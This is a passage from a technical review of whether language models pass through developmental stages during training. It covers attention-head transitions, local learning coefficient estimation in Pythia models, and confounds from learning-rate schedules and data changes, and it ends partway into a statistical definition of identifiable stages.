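The clearest case of a sharp internal change with wide effects comes from BERT, a masked language model, which predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained its 12-layer version with three random seeds. For each type of grammatical link, such as that between a verb and its object, they measured how well the best attention head attends from one linked word to the other. In all three runs, this score jumped during a steep drop in the loss between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. Accuracy at telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences began to rise sharply soon afterwards. Both jumps remained when the researchers used continuous scores and other time axes.

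They dated each jump to the step t that maximises

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

where f is the score and Δ a fixed interval. This rule could supply the dates for a synchrony test, but it has the same weakness as Kangaslahti and colleagues' dating of breakthroughs: it returns a date even for a gradual curve.

To test whether the two changes were connected, Chen and colleagues penalized attention between grammatically linked words during training. Models trained with the penalty throughout never made the jump in grammatical accuracy. When the researchers changed when syntactic attention emerged, the jump in accuracy still came after it. The penalty also made another drop in the loss come earlier, at around step 6,000, which suggests that syntactic attention had been competing with a different way of predicting words.

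This is strong evidence that one internal change can determine when another happens, though the two changes occur in sequence. It is weaker evidence of a network-wide stage, because the attention score uses only the best head for each link. A few heads could therefore account for the jump while most others changed little. BERT also has far fewer than a billion parameters.

### Roles that pass from head to head

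In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, they searched for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80 percent of the model's performance on a task. In one task, John and Mary go to a shop, John gives a drink to someone, and the model should name Mary as the recipient.

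Several types of head appeared at similar token counts in models of different sizes. Induction heads formed soon after 2 billion tokens in most models, and heads that continue sequences such as the days of the week formed at about the same time. Name movers, which copy the right name to the output, emerged between 2 and 8 billion tokens. This range spans two doublings of the token count, which is compatible with one broad, early stage boundary. But Tigges and colleagues chose these types of head for their role in two particular tasks, and in the John and Mary task the name movers rely indirectly on induction heads. They interpret the timing as support for the quantization model, because models of all sizes learned from the same data.

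After the circuits had formed, individual heads kept changing. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. The main sequence-continuing head lost its role near the end of training, just as a head in the last layer took over. Performance hardly changed. The researchers also measured how much each step of the name circuit contributed at successive checkpoints in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The contributions stayed fairly stable and generally above 50 percent, so the algorithm persisted even as the heads carrying it out changed.

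*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) reports such turnover among induction heads in larger models. The study covers ten or fewer checkpoints each of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters active. For each model, it compares the first heads to pass a test for induction with the heads that passed at the end. Of all the heads in the two groups, only about a third were in both. OLMoE's two strongest early induction heads had almost completely lost the induction pattern by the end.

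A transition in one head doesn't show how the network as a whole is changing, because another head may be taking over the same work. To test whether parts of the network change together, it makes more sense to date functions than individual heads. Delays between functions can still affect behaviour. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) finds that heads that copy a repeated subject develop before heads that suppress it in Pythia models of up to 1 billion parameters, and links this delay to a period of below-chance scores.

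### Layer by layer

Xu also tracked attention sinks, heads that put much of their attention on the first token of a text whatever it contains. In OLMo 1B they spread through most of the network between two neighbouring checkpoints:

| Layers, counted from 0 | 52 billion tokens | 117 billion | 264 billion | 3,048 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 (32 heads) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (16 heads) | 0 | 0 | 11 | 14 |
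| 3–5 (48 heads) | 0 | 19 | 39 | 47 |
| 6–15 (160 heads) | 0 | 0 | 130 | 146 |

Xu counts an attention head as a sink once its attention to the first token passes a cutoff. Eleven layers had no sinks at 117 billion training tokens but had between 6 and 16 each at 264 billion. This is the best example of layers changing together in a model of about a billion parameters, and it happened too late for learning-rate warm-up to explain it. The cutoff may make the change look sharper than it was, but it would not by itself make heads in so many layers cross it together.

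The jump did not recur in the other two models. In Pythia 1B the share of sinks rose from 11 percent at 6 billion tokens to 46 percent at 80 billion and 58 percent at the end of training. OLMoE also changed gradually, and its layer 2 acquired its first sink only after 2.5 trillion tokens, more than 100 times as many as its middle layers took. Since these are single runs of different models, the cause of the difference is unclear.

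The other types of attention head that Xu tracked did not change with the sinks either. OLMo 1B had its three induction heads by 23 billion tokens, and the jump in sinks came at about 11 times that count. Heads that attend to the previous token reached Xu's milestone one checkpoint before the jump, and heads that attend to the current token reached theirs two checkpoints before it. The jump looks like a network-wide change in one behaviour, which is not enough for a developmental stage.

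Layers can also change in a fixed order. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes research on models that learn new facts during continued pretraining. The middle and deep layers first learn to extract a fact, and the lower layers later enrich their representation of it. By contrast, the expansion and compression that Li and colleagues measured appeared in intermediate layers as well as the last one. So whether layers seem to change together depends on what researchers measure.

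### All the components of one model

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) reports the most complete data. It covers all 128 attention heads and 16 feed-forward blocks of Pythia 1B at all 154 checkpoints, on a task of closing nested brackets. The measures include each component's sensitivity, or how much small changes to its parameters alter the predictions, and its ablation effect, or how much the predictions change when its output is set to zero. Sensitivity followed nearly the same course in all components, with a median rank correlation of 0.91 between pairs. The median for ablation effects was 0.47.

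The correlation of 0.91 is weaker evidence for the stage view than it appears, because a component's sensitivity also depends on the rest of the network. Ji and colleagues attributed only 21 percent of each change in sensitivity to the component's own weights, and the rest to weights before and after it. A head could therefore seem to change along with everything else even if its own parameters stayed the same. The correlation also compares whole curves, so it can be high when components share a general trend but their main changes happen at different times.

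Changes between neighbouring checkpoints are more informative. Ji and colleagues studied these changes using the effect of slightly scaling a component's output. This effect had a correlation of 0.97 with the component's own ablation effect, but only 0.12 with the typical ablation effect across the network. The components' causal roles therefore seem to change largely independently of one another.

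This result describes later training much better than the early period when many measures change, because all but 11 of the checkpoints fall at step 1,000 or later. The correlations also adjust for the model's loss, which removes some of the change that components share. Disabling one component at a time can miss roles that components perform jointly. For example, disabling all eight heads in the first layer together has a far larger effect than the sum of the effects of disabling each one separately.

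### Sharp parts without a sharp whole

Single components may change sharply while the network as a whole has no sharp stages. This middle position fits the evidence better than either of the two main views. After the first few billion tokens, heads exchange roles while performance stays level, attention sinks form long after induction heads, and the components of Pythia 1B mostly change separately. Early training may be an exception, because several types of head appear within one or two doublings of the token count.

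Whole-network measures give conflicting results for large models. *The Ignition Index* (2026) reports finding a change point in one such measure, based on probing tasks, at step 256 in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, but none in the 1.4-billion-parameter one. Song and colleagues' measures jumped between steps 256 and 512 in the larger model. A search over only 19 checkpoints can easily miss a change, but a reorganisation of the whole network should be hard to miss.

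Intervening on training could provide stronger evidence than further correlations. *Patterning* (2026) describes how to alter the formation of the induction circuit by reweighting the training tokens that engage it most. If a component's transition is part of a network-wide stage, changing when it happens should also change when other components develop. Şahin and colleagues ran a similar test at 1 billion parameters and found that suppressing the sudden formation of induction heads did not change when accuracy on abstractive tasks began to rise.

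## Measuring the local learning coefficient in billion-parameter models

The local learning coefficient (LLC) revealed stage boundaries in a 3-million-parameter model that were barely visible in the loss. The LLC is defined for networks of any size, but in a large network nobody can directly compute the volume of low-loss parameters around a checkpoint, on which it depends, so researchers estimate the LLC by sampling. Whether it can identify stages in models with more than a billion parameters depends largely on how reliable those estimates are.

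### The sampling estimator

The sampler starts at a checkpoint w* and takes a chain of small steps around it. At each step the gradient pulls the parameters downhill, a spring term pulls them back towards the checkpoint, and random noise pushes them in all directions:

w(t+1) = w(t) − (h/2) × [nβ × g(t) + γ × (w(t) − w*)] + √h × z(t)

Here g is the gradient of the loss on a batch of text, z is standard Gaussian noise, h is the step size and γ is the strength of the spring. The factor nβ, the number of samples times an inverse temperature, sets how much the loss counts against the noise. The estimate is the average rise in loss along the chain, multiplied by the same factor:

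estimated LLC = nβ × [average of L(w(t)) − L(w*)]

Without the term that pulls the sampling chain back toward the trained weights, a long chain has an average loss of 1/(2nβ) in a direction where the loss is w². A steeper valley, such as 100w², gives the same average. If the loss is w⁴, the average is 1/(4nβ). Multiplying these averages by nβ gives 1/2 and 1/4, which are the amounts these directions contribute to the LLC.

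The spring spoils this agreement. If the loss has curvature μ (its second derivative) in some direction, that direction contributes

½ × nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

as Ji and colleagues derive for a purely quadratic loss. With nβ = 30 and γ = 300, a curvature of 1 contributes 0.05, a curvature of 10 contributes 0.25, and a curvature of 100 contributes 0.45. The true contribution is 0.5 in all three cases. The estimate can therefore rise just because the valleys become steeper, although the LLC itself ignores steepness.

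A weaker spring or a larger nβ would bring each contribution closer to 0.5, but a weak spring lets the chain move into other regions, and a large nβ makes the steps unstable. The recommended value in Watanabe's theory is β = 1/log n, which gives an nβ of about 72,000 for a million samples.

If the chain has too few steps or its step size is too small, it may not spread out fully, which makes the estimate too low. With γ = 300 and a step size of 0.00001, the variance in a nearly flat direction reaches only 26 percent of its final value after 100 steps, compared with 95 percent for a step size of 0.0001. But if the step size is too large, the chain overshoots and the estimate diverges.

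### Estimates for the Pythia models

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) estimated the LLC of nine Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers set nβ to 30 and γ to 300, and used an adaptive sampler that adjusts the step size for each parameter. Each estimate came from four chains, with 200 steps for models below a billion parameters and 100 steps for the rest. The base step size fell from 0.001 for the smallest model to 0.000003 for the largest. Because the settings differ between sizes, the researchers compared only checkpoints of the same model, assuming that the settings bias all of these in the same way.

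In the models with at least 160 million parameters, the estimated LLC rose smoothly during training. The paper mentions no plateaus, but it does not apply the slope procedure that Hoogland and colleagues used to find them. A small dip would also be easy to miss. In the 3-million-parameter model, the LLC fell in the third stage by only 3 percent of its earlier rise.

The checkpoints run from step 2,000 to step 90,000; the researchers excluded later ones because the original training runs appeared unstable. Other studies reported early boundaries in large Pythia models between steps 256 and 2,000. The LLC curves begin where that window ends, so they provide no evidence about those boundaries. The curves' smoothness is weak evidence against a conspicuous later boundary.

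Nobody knows the true LLC of a large transformer, so Urdshals and colleagues needed a check that did not depend on sampling. Their estimates were in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters, which they list among the problems with current practice as unrealistic. They chose to compare the estimates with how far each checkpoint could be compressed. If many nearby settings have almost the same loss, it should be possible to round the parameters coarsely without much harm. In a model with d parameters, a grid with q intervals per parameter has cells with a volume of about q^(−d). A cell has to fit inside the region where the loss rises by at most ε, whose volume is about ε^LLC. This gives

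bits per parameter = log₂ q ≈ (LLC/d) × log₂(1/ε)

The researchers rounded every parameter to evenly spaced values and found the smallest q that raised the loss by no more than 0.5 nats. Over much of training, this critical q increased almost linearly with the estimated LLC, and linear fits explained at least 98 percent of the variance.

This is encouraging but weaker support than it looks. The fits exclude some checkpoints, so the 98 percent applies only to the part of training where the relation holds. The formula predicts a relation that is linear in the number of bits, but the paper describes it as linear in q in one place and in bits in another. The predicted effect is also far too small. For an LLC of 500 in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the formula gives less than a ten-millionth of a bit per parameter, while this rounding scheme needs at least two bits.

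Other forms of compression agreed less well with the LLC. When the researchers replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, the compressibility of the 6.9-billion-parameter model seemed to level off late in training while its LLC kept rising. Adding noise in proportion to each parameter gave roughly the expected relation, but adding the same amount of noise to every parameter did not.

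A bigger limitation for finding stages is that both quantities grow during training. Urdshals and colleagues note that the critical q looks much the same when plotted against the training step. The comparison suggests that the estimates follow the overall growth in a model's complexity, but it does not show that they would reveal a brief pause in that growth.

### Networks whose LLC can be calculated

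A more direct test uses deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices in a row. A single matrix could compute the same function, but many combinations of matrices have the same product. For example, with two one-by-one matrices and a target of 2, any two numbers whose product is 2 fit perfectly. The parameters can therefore move in one direction without changing the loss, so the LLC is 1/2 instead of 1. Mathematicians have worked out formulas for the LLC in the general case.

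*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) used these formulas to test five samplers on linear networks with up to about 100 million parameters. Every sampler had an average error near zero at some step size, but many runs of the basic sampler described above broke down at those step sizes. Two adaptive samplers, including the type that Urdshals and colleagues used, were accurate over a wider range. In the larger networks, they also ranked networks correctly by LLC over a wider range of step sizes, including steps too small to give accurate values. This is encouraging for the study of stages, because finding a plateau depends more on measuring changes in the LLC correctly than on measuring its values accurately.

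The errors could matter for that purpose because they were not constant. In networks small enough for both calculations, the basic sampler was accurate at typical minima but underestimated the coefficient at the most degenerate ones. The adaptive sampler overestimated it at typical minima, and overestimated it less, if at all, at the most degenerate ones. A language model's degeneracy may well change during training. If so, the error would change with it, which could create a plateau or hide one.

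The benchmark also used very different settings from the Pythia estimates:

| | Pythia, Urdshals and colleagues | Linear networks, Hitchcock and Hoogland |
|---|---|---|
| nβ | 30 | about 72,000 |
| Spring strength γ | 300 | 1 |
| Steps per chain | 100 or 200 | 50,000 |
| Curvature at which a direction contributes 0.25 | 10 | 0.000014 |
| Starting point | a checkpoint during training | an exact minimum |

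The fourth row follows from the formula for quadratic losses. Its columns are only roughly comparable, because the linear networks used squared error instead of a loss in nats. Still, the gap is so large that the benchmark provides little evidence about the accuracy of the Pythia estimates.

Theory does not fill this gap. The usual proofs that such samplers reach the right distribution require the gradient to grow at most linearly with distance. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that this condition fails for linear networks with two or more layers, whose loss is a polynomial of degree four or higher. They regard the samplers' success as an open theoretical problem.

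### Samples that leave the neighbourhood

Ji and colleagues raise a different objection, based on their work on Pythia 1B. They found that under standard settings the chains moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the neighbourhood of the checkpoint. When the spring was strong enough to prevent this, the samples depended almost entirely on the spring and hardly at all on the loss.

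They avoided the problem by sampling one component of the network at a time, and only from a region where the predictions stay nearly the same. Within that region, curvature accounted for almost the whole estimate, and at one setting the correction for everything else was typically 0.03 percent. If whole models behave the same way, a strictly local estimate would add very little to ordinary measures of curvature, which missed most of the stage boundaries in Hoogland and colleagues' regression model.

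Estimates from chains that leave the region may still be useful. As Pythia 1B learned to represent the distance to the last unclosed bracket, these estimates changed with that ability (partial correlation 0.46), while none of the strictly local measures tracked it. This is a correlation in one model on one artificial task, but it suggests that the estimates reflect a real property of the model, even if that property is not the LLC.

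### Checkpoints that are not at a minimum

The LLC is defined at a local minimum of the loss, but a checkpoint from the middle of training is not at one. The sampling chain may therefore find lower losses, bringing its average loss below the checkpoint's. The estimate is then negative, which is impossible for a true LLC.

A calculation by Ji and colleagues shows how easily this happens. Let the loss in one direction be ½(u − b)², with the checkpoint at u = 0 and the minimum at u = b. A long chain then gives

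nβ / (2(nβ + γ)) − (nβ)² × b² × (nβ + 2γ) / (2(nβ + γ)²)

With nβ = 30 and γ = 300, this comes to 0.045 − 2.6b², which is negative once b exceeds 0.13. At that distance, the loss could fall by less than 0.01 nats in this direction. Raising γ does not help, because both terms shrink together. Lowering nβ helps, but the estimate then misses more of the weakly curved directions.

Hoogland and colleagues speculated that the sampler measures the LLC of a different loss function, one for which the checkpoint is at a critical point. In *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, Chen and Murfet (2025) suggest that this function may be the loss on only the patterns in the text that the model has already learned.

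They define these patterns, which they call modes, by decomposing a table of how likely each continuation is after each context. In text from the Pile, one mode links contexts such as "in response" and "in order" to the continuation "to". Leaving out the weakest modes gives a simplified version of the data. Chen and Murfet then prove that, for enough samples and a constant step size, the estimates on the full and the simplified data very probably differ by less than about

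nβ × Q × A / (γ/nβ − M) + 2nβ × B

A and B bound how strongly the missing patterns affect the gradient and the loss, Q bounds the size of the gradient, and M bounds the curvature. If the model cannot yet learn the missing patterns, A should be small, and the estimate would be almost the same as if those patterns did not exist.

The proof requires the maximum curvature, M, to be smaller than γ/nβ. In experiments on the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, Chen and Murfet used nβ = 10 and γ = 300, so M would have to be below 30. They found no measurements of M for large transformers, but in a small image network it was about 150. With Urdshals and colleagues' settings, the limit would be 10, and the proof does not cover their adaptive sampler. Chen and Murfet argue that a checkpoint is more plausibly at a minimum of the simplified loss than of the full loss, but they do not show that it is at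 one.

If they are right, the estimate measures the complexity of what a model has learned so far, which is what a search for stages needs. But the estimate would also depend on nβ. They describe nβ as a kind of resolution dial because a larger value brings rarer patterns into the estimate. Ji and colleagues' data fit this description. Over part of the range they examined, a tenfold increase in their equivalent of nβ roughly quadrupled the curvature part of the estimate, with no sign of levelling off. A plateau that appeared at only one setting of nβ would therefore be poor evidence of a stage boundary.

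### The cost of a dense curve

One estimate for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model took Urdshals and colleagues about 3.5 hours on one H200 GPU. Estimating all 154 checkpoints would take about 540 GPU-hours, or a little over three weeks on one GPU. Repeating each estimate five times at three values of nβ would raise this to about 8,100 GPU-hours, or six weeks on eight GPUs. A university group could probably get that much GPU time, so computing time is not the main obstacle.

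There may not yet be a curve that tracks the local learning coefficient of a whole billion-parameter model on ordinary text throughout training. Urdshals and colleagues' estimates cover only part of training, and nobody seems to have searched them for plateaus. Ji and colleagues used all 154 checkpoints of Pythia 1B, but their local measurements are only of single components on a bracket-matching task.

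Even a complete curve would have only four points between steps 256 and 2,000, which is too few to locate a plateau. Researchers would have to repeat the start of training and save checkpoints more often, as Şahin and colleagues did at 1 billion parameters. The loss also falls fastest in that period, so these checkpoints are probably the furthest from any minimum and give the least reliable estimates.

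## Separating the model's own transitions from the training schedule and the data

Even when several measures agree on a boundary, the training recipe may have caused it. Developers change the learning rate, batch size and training data at planned points, and these changes can bend a curve even if the network would not otherwise have gone through a transition.

### The end of warm-up

Most of the early boundaries in large Pythia models lie between steps 256 and 2,000. Pythia's learning rate peaks in the same window, at the end of warm-up. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) puts the end of warm-up at step 1,430, while van der Wal and colleagues put it at step 2,000. He, Shen and colleagues studied the readout, the matrix that turns the final state of the residual stream into a score for every token. In Pythia models with 160 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters,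 the readout changed most between steps 512 and 1,600.

The collapse in effective rank that Li and colleagues found coincides with warm-up in both Pythia and OLMo 2. Warm-up takes a similar number of steps in the two families, so the collapse could have ended because the learning rate stopped rising or because the models had made enough updates by then.

Some boundaries come before the end of warm-up, so it cannot have produced them. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues saw the probability of correct word forms begin to rise by about step 48, when the learning rate had reached only 3 percent of its peak. The jump that Song and colleagues found between steps 256 and 512 also falls well inside the warm-up. The low learning rate may still have delayed these changes.

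Warm-up can create a boundary because the loss surface curves very sharply early in training. In a direction with curvature μ, a step of plain gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ημ, where η is the learning rate. If η exceeds 2/μ, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than before. With a curvature of 100, a learning rate of 0.03 doubles the distance at each step.

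Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, measured the largest curvature of the loss in models with 93 and 170 million parameters. It rose sharply at the first update and then fell quickly. When they cut the warm-up to 16 steps, the learning rate rose before the curvature had fallen far enough. At every peak rate they tried, the loss spiked and then stalled near the end of warm-up. Anyone using plateaus in the loss to mark stage boundaries would have marked one there. The experiment shows that a schedule can produce such a plateau, but ordinary warm-ups are long enough to prevent it, so the result is not evidence that Pythia's schedule did.

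### Decay and the river valley

Under a warmup-stable-decay schedule, like the one the LLM-jp-4 team used, the loss falls slowly during the long phase of constant learning rate. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that the loss falls much faster as soon as the decay starts. Under a cosine schedule, by contrast, the improvement slows towards the end.

Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, explain the drop by comparing the loss surface to a river valley. The hillsides are steep, and the river at the bottom descends very gently. A two-dimensional example has both features:

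L(x, y) = 5x² − y/20

Here x is the steep direction and y the flat one. Each batch is only a sample of the text, so let the gradient along x carry random noise with a standard deviation of 10. At a learning rate of 0.01, the noise moves x by about 0.1 per step, while the slope pulls it a tenth of the way back to the bottom. As a result, x keeps fluctuating around the bottom, which adds 0.26 to the loss on average. Meanwhile, y moves steadily and lowers the loss by 0.025 every 1,000 steps.

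If the learning rate then falls linearly to zero over 1,000 steps, the random movements shrink, and the part of the loss due to x drops from 0.26 to about 0.02. Progress along y is half what it was in the previous 1,000 steps, but the total loss falls by about 0.25, ten times as much as before. Wen and colleagues prove a more general version for a straight river with many steep directions, in which the loss from the hillsides is proportional to the current learning rate and progress along the river is proportional to the sum of all the learning rates so far.

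To test this picture, they trained a 124-million-parameter model and computed the loss along straight lines between pairs of checkpoints. The loss dipped in the middle between checkpoints at 20 and 25 billion tokens, both from the stretch with a constant learning rate, as it would if they lay on different slopes of one valley. The loss fell smoothly between the start and the end of a learning-rate decay. *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay* (Belloni, Noci and Orvieto, 2026) reports both patterns in a 160-million-parameter language model and in a small image classifier.

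Belloni and colleagues also discuss a rival explanation by Schaipp and colleagues, based on a standard bound for convex functions, which have a single bowl-shaped basin. The bound has nearly the same shape as the loss curve. Both networks in Belloni and colleagues' study nearly always satisfied a weak form of convexity along the training path. Both explanations attribute the drop to the schedule, so the choice between them hardly matters for the question of stages.

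Learning-rate decay could affect other measures too. Belloni and colleagues found that the largest curvature increased during the decay. Sampled estimates of the LLC rise when loss valleys become steeper, so their curve would probably bend at the same point. The model may also learn different things during the decay. In Wen and colleagues' artificial language, the model learned the predictable tokens while the learning rate was constant, then mainly improved its probabilities for the uncertain ones during the decay.

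Pythia's cosine schedule begins lowering the learning rate gradually, and the rate falls fastest about halfway through training, near step 72,000. Around the same point, Nishida and colleagues saw more training examples begin to move the parameters away from their final values. They found no simple relation between the learning rate and how much examples contribute, so the timing may be a coincidence.

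### New text and larger batches

The clearest boundary from outside is a planned change of text. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, the 100 billion tokens of midtraining contained much more mathematics, code and question answering than the pretraining text. OLMo 2's developers ran midtraining three times from the same 7-billion-parameter model, using 50 billion tokens each time. Ettinger and colleagues report these average scores:

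| Tests | OLMo 3, before | OLMo 3, after | OLMo 2, before | OLMo 2, after (three runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.5 | 59.8 | 12.7 | 40.4, 41.4, 40.8 |
| Code | 19.8 | 31.9 | 7.1 | 10.4, 10.4, 10.1 |
| Multiple choice, science | 64.0 | 67.2 | 61.0 | 64.1, 64.3, 64.0 |
| Multiple choice, other | 71.9 | 78.2 | 70.6 | 74.6, 74.9, 74.9 |
| Open questions | 68.5 | 71.3 | 68.6 | 72.1, 71.8, 72.1 |

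Judged by these scores, the change meets the conditions of sharpness, synchrony, recurrence and distinct content about as well as any boundary in a large model. It took less than 2 percent of OLMo 3's training tokens, affected all five groups of tests, recurred in each of the OLMo 2 runs, and has obvious content. But the developers chose when it happened, so those conditions cannot distinguish a model's own transitions from imposed ones.

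Planned changes also tend to coincide. Ettinger and colleagues define their training periods by learning-rate schedule as well as by data. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the model's learning rate started to decay exactly when its third data mixture began, and both changes covered the last 15 percent of training. Nobody could tell from that run alone which change caused any boundary there.

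Enlarging the batch has much the same effect as lowering the learning rate. Zhou and colleagues multiplied the batch size by 16 in one run, divided the learning rate by 16 in another, and in a third multiplied the batch size by four and divided the learning rate by four. The three loss curves were nearly identical. Dividing the learning rate by four alone gave a different curve. The curve depended on the ratio of learning rate to batch size, which sets how noisy the updates are.

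Developers of large models routinely change the ratio of learning rate to batch size during training. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a 23-billion-parameter model whose batch size grew in six steps from about 1 million to 25 million tokens, with later increases after about 409 billion, 777 billion and 1.375 trillion training tokens. The learning rate rose with the square root of the batch size, so each of these later increases lowered the ratio by about a fifth. Anyone looking for stage boundaries in such a run should check these points first.

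### The order of the text

All Pythia sizes saw the same text in the same order, so a boundary they share could come from something unusual in the text at that point.

A shared data order is unlikely to explain a broad change if the text was well shuffled. Suppose one source supplies 10 percent of all sequences. Its share would typically be off by about 0.9 percentage points in a single batch of 1,024 sequences, but by only 0.03 points over 1,000 batches. Each stretch of 1,000 steps therefore has almost the same mixture as any other. Shared order is a more serious concern for rare facts, loss spikes and changes that take only a few steps.

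Further evidence comes from Nishida and colleagues, who found that several changes in the middle of training came later in smaller Pythia models, although models of every size would have encountered any peculiarity of the text at the same step. They also compared 160-million-parameter runs that differed only in starting parameters with runs that differed only in data order. Changing the order produced somewhat more variation, but the general pattern remained.

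In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) tested the effect of order much more stringently. They trained Pythia models on 300 billion tokens of the same text, either shuffled or sorted by word frequency, by the typical age at which people learn the words, or by the variety of verbs. Sorting by word frequency put more computer code early in the run and more general web text late. They then fitted a single five-state hidden Markov model to 14 statistics of the parameters. The smaller models went through the same sequence of states under every ordering, but spent different amounts of time in each state.

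The order of the states therefore does not depend on the order of the text, although their timing partly does. But the common sequence could still come from the schedule, because every run used the same learning rates and batch size. The 14 statistics also include the overall size of the parameters, which depends directly on the learning rate. Repeating a run with other random seeds, as van der Wal and colleagues did at up to 410 million parameters, does not rule this out, because the schedule stays the same. At 1 billion parameters, Elgaar and Amiri's only comparison was between shuffled text and one sorted order.

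### Experiments that would separate the causes

A boundary might occur after a certain amount of text, after a certain number of updates, at a point in the learning-rate schedule, or when particular text arrives. The table shows what should happen to it if only one of these causes is at work:

| Change to the experiment | Set by tokens | Set by updates | Set by schedule | Set by particular text |
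|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double the warm-up | stays | stays | an early boundary moves later | stays |
| Hold the rate constant after warm-up | stays | stays | a boundary due to decay disappears | stays |
| Shuffle the text differently | stays | stays | stays | moves with the text |
| Quadruple the batch, with the schedule fixed in tokens | same token count | same step, four times the tokens | same token count | same token count |
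| Average the weights of neighbouring checkpoints | stays | stays | a drop due to decay shrinks | stays |

The test in the last row requires no new training. In the two-dimensional example, averaging ten widely spaced checkpoints from the constant stretch would cut the loss due to x to a tenth, because the random displacements largely cancel. If averaged checkpoints from before the decay behave like checkpoints from after it, the decay only revealed what the model had already learned.

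Real transitions may depend on a mixture of updates and schedule. Suppose that a change needs the parameters to move a certain distance, and that the distance grows with the sum of the learning rates, S. During a linear warm-up of W steps to a peak rate η, the change then comes at step

t = √(2 × W × S / η)

Halving the warm-up would bring a change that occurs during warm-up forward by a factor of only 1.4, while quadrupling the learning rate would make it occur in half as many steps. A change after warm-up would come earlier by a quarter of the original warm-up length. In Pythia that is about 360 steps, which is hardly noticeable at step 10,000. Varying the warm-up is therefore informative mostly about early boundaries, and only if the length changes a lot or the checkpoints are closely spaced.

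### The tests so far

Researchers often vary the length of the warm-up, but usually to find the length that gives the best model. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) notes that there is little agreement on the best length, and *Why Do We Need Warm-up?* (2025) compared the performance of a 70-million-parameter model across different lengths. Neither study was designed to find developmental boundaries.

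The study by He and colleagues comes closest to the test in the table. They trained four models with 31 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, one with a warm-up of 715 steps instead of 1,430. The features of the readout typically peaked at step 64 with either warm-up. The peak moved to step 32 when they multiplied the readout's own learning rate by four, and to step 128 when they divided it by four.

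The formula above predicts these same results, so they don't show that warm-up is irrelevant. A fourfold change in the learning rate should shift the peak by a factor of two, as it did. Halving the warm-up should shift it from step 64 to about step 45, which is halfway between two saved checkpoints on a logarithmic axis, so the shift could easily be missed. He and colleagues also trained each version only once.

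Another small test, also a single run, did find an effect. *Support Before Frequency in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) studied a model that generates a sequence by refining it over several rounds instead of writing it from left to right. Adding a 384-step warm-up delayed the model's earliest transition until just before the next one, but did not reverse their order.

Zhou and colleagues provide the best evidence from training at a constant learning rate. Their models moved from steep to flatter regions of the loss landscape early in training, without any later decay in the learning rate. At 7 billion parameters, *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) reports nearly identical losses and test scores under schedules planned for 5 and 7 trillion tokens. But that comparison covered at most the first 140 billion tokens, where the two learning rates differed by less than 0.1 percent if both schedules followed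 a cosine curve, as OLMo 3's did.

Aoyama and colleagues showed, mostly in small models, that batch size strongly affects when induction heads form. Ettinger and colleagues applied averaging to a larger model, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3, by merging two midtraining runs. The merged model scored 69.7 in mathematics, compared with 66.8 and 65.4 for the separate runs. Their aim was to improve the model, not to determine when a change occurred.

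No study appears to have moved the warm-up in a model above a billion parameters to see whether a reported boundary moves with it. Compute is not the obstacle. Elgaar and Amiri used about 2,730 GPU-hours to train a 410-million-parameter model. Scaling that figure by model size and training length gives roughly 230 GPU-hours for the first 5,000 steps of a 1-billion-parameter model.

### Transitions that the schedule triggers

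Supporters of the stage view can reply that a change is still real if the training schedule triggered it. An experiment by He and colleagues supports them. The readout's learning rate affected when the readout developed, but it developed in every run, and the final losses were within 0.06 nats of each other.

The reply is less convincing for the drop in loss during decay, because that drop lasts only as long as the learning rate stays low. In the two-dimensional example, returning the learning rate to 0.01 would bring back nearly all the loss due to x within about 20 steps.

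A further test would be to raise the learning rate again after the decay. A skill that appeared during decay and survived a return to the peak rate would be a lasting change, while one that vanished would depend on low-noise updates. Wen and colleagues have already resumed training at a high rate from decayed checkpoints of models with up to 1.2 billion parameters. They compared the runs by loss, so their results don't show which skills or circuits survived.

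Changing the training data partway through can teach a model lasting skills, as OLMo 3's gain in mathematics suggests. A model trained on the same mixture from the beginning would probably have learned those skills without a boundary at that point, so such a boundary is weak evidence of how models of that size develop in general.

If the training recipe determines when transitions happen but not their order, researchers could still apply the order, though not the timing, to models trained in other ways. This matters most for frontier models, where even the order would be an extrapolation and outsiders rarely know the full training schedule.

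## What it would take to identify a stage statistically

After ruling out the schedule and the data as causes of a boundary, researchers still have to show that the measurements support stages better than an account in which training has no boundaries. They need this comparison because they could cut any curve into pieces.

### Identification, detection and interpretation

A stage structure S specifies the number of stages, the position of their boundaries, and how each measure behaves within each stage. Once researchers have decided which checkpoints to measure, with which tests and in how many runs, S implies a probability distribution P(S) over the results they could get. The structure is identifiable if no rival structure implies the same distribution:

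P(S) = P(S′) only if S = S′

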